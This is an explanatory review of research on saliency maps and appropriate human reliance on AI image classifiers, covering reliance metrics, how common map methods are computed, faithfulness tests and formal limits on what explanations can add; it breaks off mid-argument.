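# Can Saliency Maps Help People Rely on AI Appropriately in Difficult Visual Decisions?

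## Saliency maps, reliance on AI and hard visual decisions

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or an attribution map, is an overlay that marks which parts of an image most influenced an AI model's output. Suppose a volunteer in a wildlife survey photographs a streaky brown finch and cannot name it. An identification program labels it a female purple finch and adds a red glow over the head, fading to blue elsewhere. The volunteer must then decide whether to accept the label. A junior doctor faces a similar decision when a program reports a fracture in a wrist X-ray and colours a patch near the end of one bone.

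The map is supposed to help with that choice. The program is usually right, but its label alone doesn't show when it is wrong. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, give the usual reasoning: if people can see how the AI produced a recommendation, they can better judge when it is reliable. On this view, the volunteer should trust the label more if the map highlights the finch's head than if it highlights the feeder. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, describes a larger hope that people could use powerful image classifiers, stay in charge of the decision, and get better results overall. A map might also simply point out something the viewer missed. Zhang and colleagues show two noisy photographs in which the heatmap covers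 an aircraft or a cat that is easy to overlook.

How much a viewer needs this help depends on what she already knows. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ornithologist knows about habitat, migration and the differences between males and females, while a non-expert may know none of this and so may be unable to judge the AI's answer. The ornithologist has an independent view, meaning grounds for judging the correct answer apart from the AI's advice and its map. The non-expert barely has one, so a map would be most valuable to her, but she is also the least able to check it.

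### Defining and measuring reliance

AI advice is the answer the AI proposes for one case. Appropriate reliance means accepting that advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. These terms describe behavior, not attitudes such as trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Researchers therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to determine whether people followed the right advice.

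Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a demanding standard. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the person can reach 80% just by always following the AI, but the pair has to get above 80% before the person's involvement adds to accuracy.

To trace how advice changes decisions, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. Two measures come out of this:

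- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If the volunteer had written "purple finch" before she saw the program give the same label, and then kept her answer, nobody could tell whether she relied on the program or on herself.

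Reliance is harder to classify when a task has more than two possible answers, because the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues offered four labels per image and counted a switch from one wrong label to a different wrong label chosen by the AI as over-reliance.

Many real decisions don't require people to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice, and people who give one may anchor on it, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Zhang and colleagues add that asking for a first answer tends to reduce over-reliance, so over-reliance may be lower in the laboratory than in ordinary use. The design has still become standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed that measured appropriate reliance used it. Without a first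 answer, researchers can still report how often people accepted right and wrong advice, but they can't tell which mistakes people would have made without the advice.

### One hundred images

A made-up example shows why the two measures matter. A person and an AI judge the same 100 images, each with two possible answers. The person alone is right on 60, the AI is right on 80, and their errors are independent. Both are therefore right on 48 images (0.6 × 0.8), only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. The example also assumes that the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

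Suppose the person then sees the AI's label without a map. She switches to the AI's label on 24 of the 32 images where she should switch, and keeps her own answer on 6 of the 12 where she should keep it. Suppose that adding a map changes those numbers to 30 and 3.

| First answer and AI advice | Images | Finally correct, label only | Finally correct, label and map | Finally correct, perfect reliance |
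|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 24 | 30 | 32 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 81 | 92 |

Accuracy rises from 78 to 81, and the pair now outperforms the AI alone, which counts as complementary performance. The gain comes entirely from relative AI reliance, which rises from 75% to about 94%. Relative self-reliance falls from 50% to 25%, so the person catches half as many of the AI's errors as she did before. If the hospital or the survey put her there to catch those errors, the map has made her worse at that job while improving overall accuracy.

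Accuracy alone, then, does not show appropriate reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an explanation can raise accuracy solely by getting people to follow the AI more often. In the example, the person sided with the AI in 30 of the 44 disagreements with the label only, and in 39 with the map. As a rough check, suppose she had picked those 30 and 39 cases at random. She would have averaged about 74 correct answers with the label only and about 78 with the map. Following the AI more often is enough to produce a rise of this size, so her three extra correct answers are not evidence that the map helped her tell good advice from bad.

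This matters for reading the literature because accuracy was the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (16 of the 22). It also matters for the definition that Schemmer and colleagues propose, which calls reliance appropriate whenever the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. The 81 meets this yes-or-no definition, but their two separate measures are more informative here.

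This pattern appears in study results as well as in the arithmetic. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with example cases were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score slightly but did not measurably help people override wrong advice.

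The rate at which people follow an AI does not, by itself, measure whether they rely on it appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. Their decisions are 100% correct if they override only its errors, but 33.3% correct if they override it only when it is right.

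In this example, even perfect reliance gets only 92 images right, because the person and the AI agree on the wrong answer for the other 8 and no disagreement signals the error. The example also makes the generous assumption that their errors are independent. Images that are hard for people may well be hard for the AI too. In the extreme case where the person is wrong on all 20 of the images the AI gets wrong, choosing perfectly between their answers yields only 80 correct, which is no better than the AI alone, so complementary performance is impossible.

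### Good decisions and good policies

So far we have used the true answer to judge whether each act of reliance was appropriate. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard. Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's advice when, given what she knows, she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

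They imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. Grading by outcome counts this as over-reliance, though almost anyone would have advised it. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome then labels following the advice "appropriate" in one case and "inappropriate" in the other, although the lender could not have told from the applications which borrower would repay.

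The same conflict arises in the 100 images. If the person can't tell which disagreements with the AI she is right about, her best policy is to accept its answer every time. She would then get 80 right, more than the 78 she got by using her judgement. Yet under outcome grading she would have 20 cases of over-reliance, the largest number possible.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related contradiction in published experiments. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. But most of the errors turn out to be cases where the person accepted wrong advice, which suggests following the AI too much. The label-only column above shows the same pattern. The pair scores 78 against the AI's 80, and of its 22 errors, 14 are accepted wrong advice (6 where the person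 gave up a right answer, 8 where both were wrong from the start) and only 8 are rejected right advice.

Guo and colleagues address this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. The appropriate level of reliance is how often that decision-maker would side with the AI when the two answers differ. They divide the shortfall in people's scores into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases, even if the overall rate is fine. A saliency map could reduce either loss, but the hope described at the start of this section is mainly about discrimination. Telling people the AI's accuracy might be enough to correct the overall rate.

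Strategy grading seems right for judging the volunteer with the finch. She shouldn't be blamed for accepting a wrong label from a very accurate program when nothing available to her suggested an error. But strategy is harder to measure than outcomes, because researchers have to work out what she could reasonably have expected, while outcome grading requires only the true answer. A good strategy also doesn't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld concede that a policy based on people's estimates of their own accuracy relative to the AI's can lower performance if those estimates are wrong. Researchers still need outcomes to evaluate a map, provided that they report them separately for right and wrong advice and don't treat every accepted error as a failure of character.

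### Why an image is hard

A visual decision can be difficult because the relevant spot is hard to find, or because the viewer sees it but doesn't know how to interpret it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, the radiologist's gaze rested near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still made the wrong decision.

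The line between the last two groups is uncertain. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* criticises its reliance on a single cut-off in gaze time, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. Sources also differ on how often readers fail to notice an abnormality and how often they notice but misinterpret it, though both errors are common in each source. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of errors to failures to notice and 20–40% to misinterpretation. Kundel and Nodine's figures are 55% and 45% if the short glances are counted as failures to notice.

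The finch belongs almost entirely to the second kind. It fills the frame, and the volunteer is already looking at its head. But female purple finches and female house finches look much alike, and she doesn't know that a bold pale stripe above the eye favours the purple finch. Telling apart such similar classes is called fine-grained classification. A field guide could supply the knowledge she lacks, but in other images the evidence itself is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues took their photographs from a dataset made by Steyvers and colleagues, who had added noise to them. They wanted images with more than one plausible answer, and they compare this kind of difficulty to that of medical diagnoses.

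A saliency map seems more useful when the difficulty is finding something. If the map draws the doctor's eye to a hairline crack she had missed, she may be able to judge the crack herself. But highlighting the finch's head directs the volunteer to a place she had already examined. Müller repeats a common criticism that saliency maps show which areas are relevant but not how the model uses the information in them.

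### Judging the image and judging the AI

Müller also distinguishes two kinds of task that researchers give people along with a map. In image-focused tasks, people decide something about the image, such as whether it shows a fracture or which species a bird belongs to. In AI-focused tasks, they judge the model, for instance by predicting its output or finding its biases.

The same map can be very useful in one task and of little use in the other. Suppose the map highlights some lettering in the corner of the wrist X-ray. This is important to an engineer auditing the program, because the program may be responding to the lettering instead of the bone. The doctor has reason to be wary of the program's answer, but it could still be correct, and she still doesn't know whether the wrist is broken. Müller's review found benefits less often in image-focused tasks than in AI-focused ones.

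Accepting or rejecting AI advice is an image-focused task. If the advice is about a wrist X-ray, whether the doctor chose well depends on the state of the wrist. This is confusing because a doctor who can't read the X-ray may try to find the answer by judging the program, using the saliency map as evidence. An experiment in which people used maps to spot a biased model does not establish that this will work for her.

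## How a saliency map is computed and what it leaves out

A doctor who treats a saliency map as evidence about the program needs to know what its colours measure, which depends on how the software computed them. Most of the maps discussed here come from gradient methods, Grad-CAM or perturbation methods.

All of them start from the classifier's output. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, its probability is

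$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The score depends on one class. The probability depends on all of them.

### Gradient methods

The simplest kind of map measures how fast a class's score changes when one pixel changes slightly. That rate is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it in three steps:

1. Choose a class, usually the one the model ranks first.
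2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of that class's score for every pixel value.
3. Drop the plus and minus signs. In a colour image, keep the largest of the pixel's three values (red, green and blue).

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of image $I$, with colour channel $h$, this gives

$$M_{ij} = \max_h \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijh}} \right|$$

The calculation needs only one backward pass, so it is fast. But because the map leaves out the signs of the gradients, a bright spot doesn't show whether making that pixel brighter would raise or lower the score.

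Gradients also miss evidence that has already had its full effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a toy model with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no importance, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

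Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, typically a black image. It moves from the baseline to the real image in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy model, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

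The choice of baseline matters, though. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets a value of zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. The map therefore can't highlight the blackest part of a bird's black cap, even if the cap identifies the bird.

### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

Inside a convolutional network, learned filters respond to patterns at different places in the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a feature map, which is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, combines the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. It first gives each channel $k$ a weight by averaging the gradients of the class score over the $Z$ cells of that channel's grid $A^k$:

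$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose the finch program had only two channels and a 2-by-2 grid, with the bird's head in the upper left. For the class "purple finch", the four gradients in channel 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those in channel 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2. Each cell of the map is then 0.5 times that cell's response in channel 1, minus 0.2 times its response in channel 2.

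| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (head) | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |

The software stretches this grid over the photograph, and the volunteer sees a red glow over the head that fades to blue. The fade looks smooth because the software fills in the values between cells. A real grid is finer (14 by 14 in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used) but still much coarser than the photograph. The two lower cells, which counted slightly against "purple finch", look the same as cells that made no difference.

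### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply.

*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives one formula for scoring a covered area, $1 - p^M/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the class in the full image and $p^M$ is its probability when the area is covered. A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.75. The program repeats this for many positions, adds up the scores and rescales them.

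LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers several areas at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The software divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random combinations of them and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each altered image $z$. It then fits a simple formula, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches remain. The fit minimises

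$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The map shows the patches with the largest positive weights in $w$.

These methods don't need access to the model's internals, but they are slow. They also test the model on photographs with grey patches, which are unlike any image in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the model's output might fall for that reason alone.

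### What the output leaves out

Whichever method produces it, the map gives each location a number but doesn't record which property of that location mattered. In the worked example, the head's 1.8 came from responses of 4 and 1, but responses of 3.6 and 0 would have given the same number. The volunteer can't tell from the map whether the program used the stripe above the eye, the shape of the beak or the blur behind the head. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that although their method, Grad-CAM, easily locates a cat, its coarse map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They combined Grad-CAM with a finer method, Guided Backpropagation, to bring out the stripes.

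Some properties of an image have no specific location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole photograph.

The map also doesn't show how the predicted class compares with rival classes. Suppose the two channel weights for "house finch" are 0.4 and −0.1. The same calculation gives 1.5, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, so that map also highlights the head. The head matters to both answers, and the map for "purple finch" doesn't show why the model chose that one. Software can draw a map for each of the leading classes, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for a model's top three, but the volunteer would still have to work out what distinguishes the classes.

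Occlusion usually measures a class's probability, which also depends on the scores of competing classes, but it doesn't identify those classes. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the top label at each position of the grey square. When the square covered the dog's face but left a ball visible, the top label changed to "tennis ball". A heatmap of the drop in the original label's probability doesn't show which label replaced it.

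Finally, the map doesn't show how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose the model chooses between only two finches and gives "purple finch" a score of 5. The probability of purple finch is about 52% if "house finch" scores 4.9 and about 98% if it scores 1. Subtracting a constant from the house finch score can turn the first case into the second without changing a gradient or Grad-CAM map for the purple finch score. Even the probability is only the model's estimate, which may be too high. Software also commonly rescales each map to its own maximum, so weak evidence can look as red as strong evidence.

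### Whether maps reflect the model

These omissions would matter less if the volunteer could be sure that the program had used the highlighted area. But an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model used, is hard to judge by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

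They then ran two tests. The first replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, block by block from the output end, and recomputed the maps after each block. A map that depends on what the model learned should change.

- Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change.
- Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the model they destroyed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that brought out the tiger cat's stripes.
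- Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several blocks.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but could only guess on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and the Integrated Gradients map still showed the digit's shape. The researchers attribute the Integrated Gradients result to the method's formula, which multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random.

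Failing these tests is a serious problem for any use that depends on what the model learned. Passing them does not show that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong regions. Researchers still use the first test on newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

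In *Feature salience*, a more recent study, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) changed what the model learned while keeping the test images the same. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The first group of networks used the clue, as shown by the drop in their score from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

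The maps differed little between networks that had learned the watermark as a clue and those that had learned it as irrelevant clutter. In all three conditions, pixels under a watermark received about twice the average importance, compared with about the average when the same images had no watermark. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, depending on the method, while what the network had learned about it explained 2% to 3%.

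A saliency map that gives importance to an irrelevant watermark isn't necessarily wrong. If the mark covers part of the dog, a good model may have to use it to correct for its effect on the pixels underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the mark affected their output too. But these effects don't explain why the maps were so similar for networks that had learned to treat the mark as a sign of a dog and networks that hadn't. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow whatever stands out in the image. When they stored the same pictures with low numbers for bright pixels instead of high ones, some methods gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it.

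Bright lettering in the corner of the doctor's X-ray might therefore light up on the map just because it is bright and has sharp edges. The experiment covered five methods, including Integrated Gradients, but not Grad-CAM, the most familiar kind of heatmap, so it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM has the same problem.

### Maps and radiologists' outlines

Another test of a map is whether it marks the place an expert would. In a benchmark on chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human comparison. The researchers ran seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and converted the heatmaps into outlines. They measured overlap (the area two outlines share, divided by the area that either covers) and hit rate (how often the map's highest point fell inside the first two radiologists' outline).

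Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods but fell well short of the radiologists. Its overlap was 24% lower on average and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM had significantly better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, but its hit rate was not significantly better on any.

The map could be poor even when the classifier was good. The model detected medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well (0.969 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1), but the map's highest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

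Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings, and its gap to the radiologists was also wider there. The researchers suspect that its coarse grid is the cause. If software stretches 14 cells across an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 140 pixels wide. Grad-CAM would probably locate hairline fractures poorly for the same reason, but the benchmark didn't test them because its images included too few.

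These poor results may reflect faults in the saliency methods, the model, or both. Suppose a program correctly reports a collapsed lung and the map highlights a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. The program may be using the tube, in which case the map correctly reveals a flaw in the model. Or the program may be using the lung, in which case the method has put the highlight in the wrong place. The overlap score is poor either way. The benchmark's researchers say they can't separate these explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2017, so they derived their method from formal requirements.

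A map may also cover only part of the finding a radiologist outlined without anything being wrong, because a classifier needs only enough evidence to pick a class. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad found that Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average in a set of everyday photographs. They argue that we should expect partial coverage from a map of a classifier's decision.

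When several methods are applied to one model, differences between their maps can't be due to the model. Somani and Prasad made this comparison and found that the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4 on the same images. The two methods measure different things, so low overlap doesn't mean either map is wrong. But someone who sees only one map can't tell how different the other would look.

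### When the evidence may have no location

AI-generated photographs are an extreme case. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for fake photographs in online product reviews and asked whether a heatmap could justify the detector's verdict to someone who appeals it. They describe the evidence as a statistical pattern spread over the whole frame, so there may be no specific feature to point to, like the fracture.

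The researchers' first detector shows how misleading a saliency map could be. It separated real from generated photographs almost perfectly, scoring 0.9999 out of 1, but the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated photographs to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats. A saliency map would still have highlighted something in the photograph, perhaps a sleeve or a table edge, but nobody could have told from it that the detector was relying on the file format.

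They later trained a better detector on photographs with the same final encoding and tested 17 kinds of map on it. A map passed if blurring the areas it highlighted lowered the detector's score more than blurring the areas highlighted by a random map. Twelve of the 17 passed on real photographs that AI had edited in one place, but only 8 passed on fully generated photographs. No version of Grad-CAM passed on either type.

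A map could pass without marking the right place. Occlusion passed on the edited photographs, but it matched the edited area much less closely than a blob placed at the centre of every image (0.26 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect). The results also depended on the set-up. With an earlier detector that called nearly every edited photograph real, no map beat the random one, and replacing highlighted areas with a flat colour instead of a blur reversed the results for one family of maps. Kuturin and colleagues didn't test whether any of the maps help a person decide.

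### Mathematical scores and usefulness to people

Researchers often compare saliency methods with mathematical metrics, which are much cheaper than experiments with people. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) checked whether the metrics agree with the results of such experiments. They showed 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology, maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 classes, such as ostriches, participants saw three photographs with their maps. Participants then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

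Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, including how far the class probability falls when the software blacks out highlighted pixels. This is the method that stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues destroyed the model. Yet participants did best with Grad-CAM:

| Method | Metrics on which it scored best (of 7) | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong predictions |
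|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 1 | 21 points | 40% |

The differences between people's results are small, and the gap in wrong predictions between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation could be due to chance. Participants reported about the same trust and satisfaction with all three maps, so their opinions were no guide to which one helped them most.

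The metrics also predicted poorly which individual maps helped. Only two of the seven, the blackout metric and the share of the highlighting that fell on the object, were associated with better estimates wherever they had a statistically significant effect. Each of the other five was associated with worse estimates for at least one method. These associations are tentative because they are based on only 12 classes.

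These findings all come from an AI-focused task, in which participants judged the classifier and didn't need help recognising an ostrich themselves. The experiment also had no group without maps, so its results rank the three methods without showing whether any of them was better than no map.

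## Whether a map can add information about the right answer

Suppose the finch program came with a saliency map that marked exactly what the program had used. The volunteer would learn something about the program. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses a formal argument to answer the separate question of whether she would also learn something about the bird.

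### The truth, the model and the person

They begin with three functions of an input $X$, such as a photograph:

- $f(X)$ is the true answer, $Y$.
- $g(X)$ is the model's answer, $\hat{Y}$.
- $z(X)$ records whether the model is wrong. It equals 1 if $f(X) \neq g(X)$ and 0 otherwise.

The person has her own approximation of each. $f^H$ is what she thinks the bird is, $g^H$ is what she thinks the program will answer, and $z^H$ is whether she thinks the program is wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed 30 experiments on explanations and matched every behavioural measure of understanding in them to one of these three.

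Once the program displays its label, the volunteer no longer has to predict its answer, but she still has to work out what the bird is and whether the program is wrong. With only two candidate species, these are the same problem, because if "purple finch" is wrong, the bird must be a house finch.

How hard that problem is depends on what she knows. In what Chen and colleagues call an emulation task, people's own labels are the standard of truth. When the task is recognising everyday objects, for example, a person who sees the label "ostrich" knows at once whether it is right. In a discovery task, people don't reliably know the answer. The finch and the wrist X-ray are discovery tasks, although there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

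The last ingredient is $H$, the person's task-specific intuitions, meaning her beliefs about the subject, such as where finches differ. $H$ excludes general skills, such as knowing that red means important on a heatmap.

### Two theorems

By Theorem 1, an explanation derived from $g$ can help a person predict the model's label when she can't see it. By Theorem 2, once she can see the label, an explanation derived from $g$ alone can't improve her judgment of the true answer, or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what the label already contributed, unless we assume something about her intuitions. Complementary performance in discovery tasks is therefore impossible without some assumption about people's intuitions.

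The proof of Theorem 2 for discovery tasks, with its consequence for complementary performance, goes roughly like this:

1. Software computes the map from the model and the photograph. No step uses the true species.
2. If we hold the photograph and the model constant, the map can't vary. Had the same pixels come from a house finch instead of a purple finch, the volunteer would see the same red glow over the head. In statistical terms, the explanation $E$ is independent of $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$ and $g$. Chen and colleagues read this off a causal diagram with a standard test called d-separation.
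3. They assume that the label is the model's best answer. The model can't output a bad label while its explanation holds information that would have let it output a better one.
4. A person with no intuitions about the task can therefore do no better than accept the label every time, with or without a map. The pair then scores exactly what the AI scores alone.

Their illustration is an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. A program labels a text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the program associates this string of symbols with that category, as Theorem 1 allows, but not whether the text is about sport, because "basketball" means nothing to it. A developer who can read the text already knows the topic, so learning what the program relies on can help her understand when it fails.

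The volunteer is somewhere between the alien and the developer, and two kinds of intuition could help her. The first is about relevance, meaning whether the model uses the right part of the input. If she knows the two finches differ mainly around the head, she has reason to doubt a label when the map highlights the feeder. The second is about mechanism, meaning whether the model draws the right conclusion from that part. A saliency map helps her little with this because it shows only location.

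Intuitions about relevance can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss programs that detect fake hotel reviews and sometimes highlight the word "Chicago". They first use the word as an example of something a person would know to be irrelevant, which would make the highlight a reason for doubt. Later they explain that it was a real clue in one dataset, because paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a review are less likely to mention specifics such as the neighbourhood. A reader who trusted her first intuition would therefore have rejected good advice. An explanation can also help by teaching the reader something new, as this one would have done for anyone who worked out why "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review.

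### An experiment that took intuitions away

Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions with 242 adults in the United States. Each participant saw eight profiles and predicted whether the person earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The 136 people in the regular group saw the person's education and age. The other 106 saw the same facts as numbers called "feature A" and "feature B", so they had little basis for an opinion. Everyone also saw an AI prediction and a note showing which of the two features had mattered most. The researchers wrote these predictions and explanations themselves, instead of using a real model, so that they could control every combination.

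The paper reports that the anonymised group agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time and the regular group 54.32%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This fits the theory, in which a person without intuitions has no reason to disagree. But an appendix table that breaks agreement down by type of profile shows the anonymised group agreeing only 39% to 49% of the time, with an average of about 45%. If the table is right, hiding the features made people agree less. The headline result is therefore weak support for the theory until someone resolves the conflict.

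A second comparison covers 70 people in the regular group who had the expected intuitions that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Every profile paired high education with low age or the reverse, so these people had a likely answer before they saw any advice.

| AI prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| As these people would expect | Education | 90.71% |
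| As these people would expect | Age | 83.57% |
| Opposite to what they would expect | Education | 22.14% |
| Opposite to what they would expect | Age | 25.00% |

The predictions are the same in the top two rows, so comparing those rows isolates the effect of the explanation. Highlighting age, which made little sense to these participants, lowered agreement with the AI by about 7 points. The prediction itself had a much larger effect, around 60 points.

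So people checked the explanation against what they believed. We don't know whether this made them right more often, because the profiles were invented and the experiment measured only agreement. It also used two facts about a person and no images. A photograph contains far more than two features, and a red patch on a saliency map identifies a feature much less precisely than the word "age" does.

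### The same limit in decision theory

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar limit by asking how much an explanation could improve decisions. They define a decision problem by an unknown state of the world $s$, the available actions $a$, a payoff $u(a,s)$ and the signals the decision-maker sees. In one of their examples, the state is whether a patient has a disease and the action is whether to take a biopsy. The signals are a chest X-ray $X$, a model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ and an explanation $Z$. The payoff for a biopsy is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and the payoff for doing nothing is a fixed amount in between.

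They then imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each state occurs with each possible signal and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. If she sees the signals $V$, her average score is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big]$$

Proposition 1 is that the explanation leaves this score unchanged:

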